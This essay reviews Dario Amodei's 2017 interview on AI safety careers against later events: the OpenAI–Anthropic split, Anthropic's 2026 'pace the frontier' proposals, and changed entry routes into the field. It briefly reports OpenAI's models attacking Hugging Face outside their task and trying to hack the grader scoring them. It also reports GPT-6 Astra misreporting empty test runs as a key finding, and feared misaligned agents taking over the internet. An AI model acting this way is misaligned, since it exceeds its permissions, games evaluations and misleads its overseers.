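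In 2017 Amodei thought there was "maybe" a better than 50 percent chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as it got closer. An AI's goals might be easy to separate from its tasks, so that it could scan brains without getting confused about human values. Or safety might be an area of machine learning where hardly anyone had tried yet. Wiblin asked whether that meant the risks were overblown, and Amodei compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is the right thing to do even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

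In September 2025, Axios quoted him as seeing a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". That figure covers bad outcomes of every kind, while his 2017 figure was the chance that researchers would find out how to make AGI safe. Things could go badly even if researchers succeeded, for example if a dictator misused an AGI that its makers understood perfectly, and they could go well without that understanding if a company got lucky. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether he became more worried. He has also come to dislike how people use such numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the odds depend on what developers and governments do.

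How to make AGI safe is still unclear. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in 2026 is good evidence of that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that the targets had nothing to do with the models' task, and that the models also tried to hack into the grader that scored their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He doesn't treat the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

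VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. This is hearsay about opinion inside two companies, although Amodei confirmed part of it. He could still be right, because his prediction was about what happens as AGI approaches, and he never said how close AGI would have to be.

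### Whether sooner was worse

Amodei gave Wiblin no date for AGI. Asked whether it would be better or worse if AI arrived sooner, he said it was hard to know. He thought more time was always better from the standpoint of safety alone. But some of the hardest problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay "just delays the crunch period". Wiblin compared this to a student who writes an essay the night before it is due, whatever the deadline.

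A couple of years before the interview, Amodei had often argued that AGI should come soon because the world was fairly peaceful. By July 2017, after a year of upheaval in Western politics and with North Korea testing long-range missiles, he was no longer sure. He thought the trouble didn't matter much if it was temporary, but that waiting too long might be bad if the world was steadily getting worse. He said he had little control over the speed of the field and preferred to work on things he could control.

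One of those was cooperation. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and the joint experiment on human preferences was partly a way of getting the two laboratories to work together. He argued that when people at the main organisations are friends, they can settle disagreements without fear. He wasn't sure how this would work with more organisations, or with those that would join in once they saw how powerful AI was. He also hoped that the builders of the first AGI might at first use it only for advice on the situation they had created.

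### The case that OpenAI made things worse

Some people who worried about the dangers of AI thought OpenAI might cause them. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post that had comments by April 2017, Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued that the laboratory did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

OpenAI may have put pressure on DeepMind to hurry. DeepMind had been well ahead, and a laboratory with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its work. A credible rival leaves it less time. Each side trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to hurry, and each speeds up when it sees the other hurrying. OpenAI also published its results, which helped others who might care less about safety.

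Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would lead nowhere near superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the long-run problem. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI and three similar organisations combined, and that it would also take up Karnofsky's time. Hoffman had shared a house with Christiano and called him one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety he knew, but he couldn't see why safety work and the race for capability belonged in one organisation.

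Several of his readers could, including one who wrote that researchers ignored MIRI but would listen to a laboratory that did excellent work of its own. Others said he had misunderstood the field, because Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had strong groups before OpenAI existed, and DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done far more to increase competition in Asia than OpenAI had. Amodei gave Wiblin OpenAI's own answer, that safety researchers have to work at the forefront of AI to do the research properly and to be in a position to put it into the final system.

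The half of Hoffman's argument that he thought more likely to apply now looks wrong, since OpenAI's research turned out to matter a great deal. The other half looks much better, because a race did follow, and OpenAI set off much of it with ChatGPT. His critics may still be right that someone else would have started it a little later, but no one can test that. Being at the forefront did let safety researchers put methods such as RLHF into real products, though those products also attracted money and rivals.

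### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Wiblin asked whether OpenAI could sell services if it needed more computing power. Amodei said he was no expert, but he wasn't sure a nonprofit could sell things. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, under the nonprofit's control, that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

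Amodei had said he wanted to stay at OpenAI and work on safety until AGI arrived. He rose to vice president of research, worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and left in 2020 after conflicts with Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders. His sister Daniela and nine other employees left too. In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI staff, including Olah, founded Anthropic. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it asked Amodei about taking the job and merging the companies, and he declined both. In 2017 he had hoped that friendship would hold separate organisations together, but it had not prevented the split within OpenAI.

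By Hoffman's reasoning, Anthropic repeated OpenAI's mistake by becoming one more safety-minded competitor near the front. Amodei defends Anthropic with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone chooses Anthropic over another company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the other company why, and he says that company then usually takes more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is a large part of what Hoffman had said.

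Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. They first sold at $83 and had reached about $99 by the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Bloomberg put Amodei's fortune at $21.6 billion that month. In 2017 he had told Wiblin, "Personally, I've no interest in getting rich from AGI", and explained that AGI would change what money meant. He became rich from earlier systems, before AGI could bring about that change. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At Bloomberg's figure, he would give away about $17 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge is consistent with what he said in 2017, but it doesn't change his company's interest in selling more AI.

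### Pacing the frontier

Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he wasn't trying to slow AI down. In September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow it down, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those models but more capable could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

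He called for independent evaluators inside every leading laboratory, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian states, especially China. The November essay turned these proposals into an outline for US legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside audits, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could block a training run or a release.

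Amodei's view on delay has changed less than it seems. In 2017 he said that delay doesn't help if the hardest problems only become solvable at the end. He applies the same argument to 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He writes that the models of the time were too weak to deceive or scheme, so studying them during a pause would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models are strong enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the crunch period has begun, extending it makes sense. But the bacteria comparison is in some tension with his older case for starting early, which was that weak systems can teach us about strong ones.

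Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that a pause might let authoritarian states build AI first and would deprive people of its benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that, it would stop building AI.

Anthropic's own first steps were modest. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also promised to wait 14 days, not 60 to 90, before using a new model for research on its successors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) made clear that he thought this was extremely weak. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing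 to slow to 50, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within the "year or two" that Amodei says would make a real difference. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with the older models during each wait.

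Other critics distrust Amodei's motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his reasoning that big laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses that build many small custom models can't. This would be a strong objection to a law that covered everyone. Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, so the strength of the objection depends on where Congress set the threshold. A high threshold would leave out smaller models that safety advocates also worry about.

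Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation and agrees that an unrestrained race is the worst arrangement, but he doesn't want the company that is winning to set the rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay, and a slower race benefits whoever is ahead. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write the law.

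His rivals did respond. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories put aside years of feuding and endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed, which is close to what Amodei had hoped for in 2017, though fear seems to have played a larger part than friendship. At the end of the month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December there was still no new law, and the 14-day wait applied only to Anthropic.

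## His advice on entering AI safety research, and how it has aged

In the second half of the interview, Amodei told listeners how to get a job like his. He said a safety researcher needed an extremely strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety, and he thought only the machine learning background was scarce. OpenAI did not lower its bar for people who wanted to work on safety. He was nervous even about mathematicians who worked on safety without knowing machine learning. He said anyone who thinks machine learning systems can't be made safe should know enough to explain why and what the alternatives are.

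### A doctorate, or something like it

For a young student, the natural route was a PhD in machine learning. Amodei suggested Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and said OpenAI hired from such places partly because it knew the professors. But he repeatedly mentioned other routes. Some people left a PhD after a year or two, took an internship at OpenAI or DeepMind and stayed. Google Brain ran a one-year residency that taught machine learning to people from other fields. Olah had no degree, though Amodei warned that people without credentials had to show more ability.

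Wiblin asked whether 25 was too late to start for someone with a degree in, say, economics. Amodei answered that he had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because he already had a doctorate in physics from Princeton.

He generally advised people to choose industry labs over universities, though he admitted he was "a bit biased". Industry labs had more computing power, which he thought was partly why they had been winning the competition for talent. He didn't think safety researchers were risking their careers, because they had the same skills as everyone else in machine learning. As an example of how those skills transferred, someone had recently left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla.

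This was good advice for the people who first heard it. A student who began a five-year PhD in autumn 2017 would have finished in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. But faster routes soon appeared. 80,000 Hours' archive page *AI safety technical research* lists a November 2018 guide to entering the field as an engineer, written with Catherine Olsson of Google Brain, and a podcast episode called "PhD or programming?".

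The point about resources still holds. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) notes that safety researchers at leading companies may get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would elsewhere. It also says people can learn many of the skills in a short course, a degree or an ordinary software job at a large technology company.

### Implement a paper and see if you like it

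Amodei suggested that people test their fit for research by choosing a model from a recent paper, coding it themselves and trying to get it working quickly. He said anyone who found this painful wouldn't enjoy research in safety or anywhere else in AI, but that finding it addictive was a good sign. He called the exercise a good proxy for how well a person would do in graduate school and on OpenAI's hiring test, and said this kind of work would make up more than half of the job.

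Amodei told Wiblin that a 17-year-old could do it at home with the programming language Python, Google's TensorFlow software and a graphics card costing about $1,000. Most adults in rich countries could afford the card but most 17-year-olds couldn't, so he had several times considered a grant programme to buy them one.

He suggested starting with three methods from reinforcement learning. In deep Q-learning, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well from then on. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each move, training pushes the estimate towards

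r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and "max" selects the highest estimate among the actions available there. γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1, the highest next estimate is 20 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.

Policy gradients train the network to choose actions directly. The network gives each possible action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. A3C, the third method, combines the two ideas. One part of the network chooses actions while another predicts future reward, and training favours actions that turn out better than predicted. Many copies of the agent play at once and update a shared network without waiting for each other.

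Policy gradients have lasted best, since the algorithms that usually train language models on human feedback are policy gradient methods. His list left out the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers had published only the month before. Anyone who followed his other suggestion and watched Reddit's machine learning forum for new papers would soon have come across it. The software dated faster. In 2024, an OpenAI advertisement for alignment researchers gave PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival, as its example of relevant experience.

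Others came to treat replicating papers as a credential. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) suggests that people who can't get an internship, an engineering job or a master's place could spend three months replicating papers and putting the code on GitHub. Amodei had mainly meant the exercise as a way for people to find out about themselves. AI has made it less useful for both purposes, though to different degrees.

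### What AI has done to the test

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The newsletter Latent Space, after trying OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model could automate much of the company's own AI engineering. OpenAI had been generous with trial access, but few people would now dispute the general point. An employer can therefore learn very little from a collection of replicated papers, because a model may have written all of it. A person can still replicate papers alone to find out whether they enjoy it, but that work takes up much less of the job than it did in 2017.

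The rest of the job has been harder to automate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models the tasks its own staff do and graded the results as it would an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about what those models could do.

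Three weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six newer or competing models met the standard for employees. But Epoch already uses AI to make some of its basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The tasks come from one small organisation and most don't involve training neural networks, so they are only a rough guide to work at a laboratory.

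The mistake with the empty runs is still telling, because people who have spent months getting models to work by hand tend to suspect the set-up before they believe a surprising result. Amodei called this kind of intuition "a knack" that comes with practice. If he is right, his exercise may now be more useful as training than as a test. Nobody knows yet whether people can develop the same knack by checking AI-written code.

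They may not have long to find out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could not have both AI and human researchers. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

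The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. That estimate is uncertain, as METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues also published the forecast quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. But even a roughly correct forecast would undermine the case for a PhD, because a student who started one this autumn would finish in about 2031. Safety researchers would still be needed to decide whether to trust research done by AI, but spending five years preparing for that job seems unwise.

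### Where newcomers go now

In 2017 Amodei and Wiblin needed only a minute or two to name the places that worked on AI safety: OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Google has since merged Brain into DeepMind, and the Oxford institute has closed. The 80,000 Hours job board now describes MIRI as focusing on policy and communications. In November 2026 the board covered about 50 organisations, most working on AI, including government institutes in Britain and the European Union.

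Several of them exist mainly to bring people into the field. MATS pairs newcomers with mentors in alignment research, ARENA teaches technical skills, ERA runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, and BlueDot Impact offers courses. They serve a similar purpose to Google's machine learning residency, and take months rather than the years needed for a PhD. The board also listed 26 openings in American policy fellowships. Amodei had mentioned policy work as the second main direction at OpenAI, but gave no advice on how to enter it.

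Employers' complaints have changed too. Conor Barnes manages the job board and hears from both applicants and hiring managers. In *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, he explains that applicants with great credentials often still don't fit, because many roles need particular skills and a detailed understanding of AI safety or of effective altruism, the movement that 80,000 Hours belongs to. Organisations also lack managers, so they may be unable to take on the people they need. This is one well-placed person's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that Amodei's second ingredient has become harder to find than he thought, at least in the form employers want. Many people care about safety, but fewer know the field's arguments well enough to choose a useful problem.

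80,000 Hours, meanwhile, has become much more urgent about AI. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Barnes thought AI had created an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The board kept junior jobs in those areas, largely in the hope that people would learn skills there and later bring them to AI. Since the charity first turned towards AI in 2025, roughly 88 percent of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles. Barnes also argued that people rarely need to stay in another field to find work that suits them, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications. This advice is for a much wider group than Amodei's, which was for very talented machine learning researchers.

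### Should safety-minded people join the leading laboratories?

Amodei ended the interview by inviting applications to OpenAI and recommending DeepMind's safety team as well. Wiblin added that 80,000 Hours was coaching people for jobs at places like OpenAI, which he called some of the most valuable roles anyone could take.

In July 2024, a writer on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) argued that OpenAI no longer deserved trust. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very powerful AI, provided far less, and disbanded the team when its leader left. It had also used agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreements. Helen Toner, a former board member,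 said the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. They would need to understand what they were joining and keep thinking for themselves, and a job board can't select for that.

Barnes agreed about OpenAI but defended the job board, replying that a listing was not an endorsement and that the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Even a reckless company wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and the world is safer if it succeeds. The cut was substantial, because earlier that year 80,000 Hours had still defended listing some jobs at AI labs with no safety focus, for the skills and contacts people could gain there.

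Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a job that was safety in name only. Raemon thought there was a 60 percent chance that one job OpenAI was advertising as alignment research was ordinary work on making models more capable. Barnes said 80,000 Hours already left some roles off its job board for this reason, and would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year or whose stated goal drifted away from safety.

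The team OpenAI disbanded had published research, so it would have passed this test. Outsiders can check publications, which is better than relying on trust, but publications only show that a team is working, not that the company will listen to it or keep it. The other hard question in the discussion was who would do excellent safety work at OpenAI but learn of the job only from this board, since everyone in the field has heard of OpenAI. A listing probably matters most to people who are hesitating, and they are the most likely to read it as approval despite any disclaimer.

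80,000 Hours was rewriting its own advice at the time. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote on the EA Forum that the previous year's events had made the charity more worried about jobs at leading AI laboratories. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many roles" at these laboratories could do a lot to reduce risk, and listed the chance to influence a laboratory's approach among the advantages. The revised review, whose recommendation is "it's complicated", says "some roles" could do so and that changing a company from within probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

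The review now advises readers to avoid most jobs at these companies unless they trust the leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed, because most of the work speeds up AI, either directly or by bringing in money. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found rapid growth in roles that bring products to market, which makes the warning more relevant than when the charity wrote it. The review also rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company hires the person it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, hiring that person does more harm than hiring someone else.

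80,000 Hours still favours safety research itself, though it concedes that RLHF made models easier to control and arguably sped up the field. It advises people who do join an AI company to keep friends outside it and enough savings to quit. Amodei had presented the pay and career prospects as a plain advantage, but the review warns that high pay can keep people in a job after they have decided they should leave.

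The charity isn't a neutral adviser here, because its largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Karnofsky co-founded. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The review discloses this, but in a footnote to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles. The disclosure matters most in the passage comparing how responsible the companies are, which sets out three concerns about OpenAI and reports that an outside scorecard ranked Anthropic first.

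80,000 Hours still lists jobs at OpenAI on its job board. In November 2026 the board had 28 jobs at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic. Beside each company, 80,000 Hours notes that it includes only the company's safety, policy and security roles.
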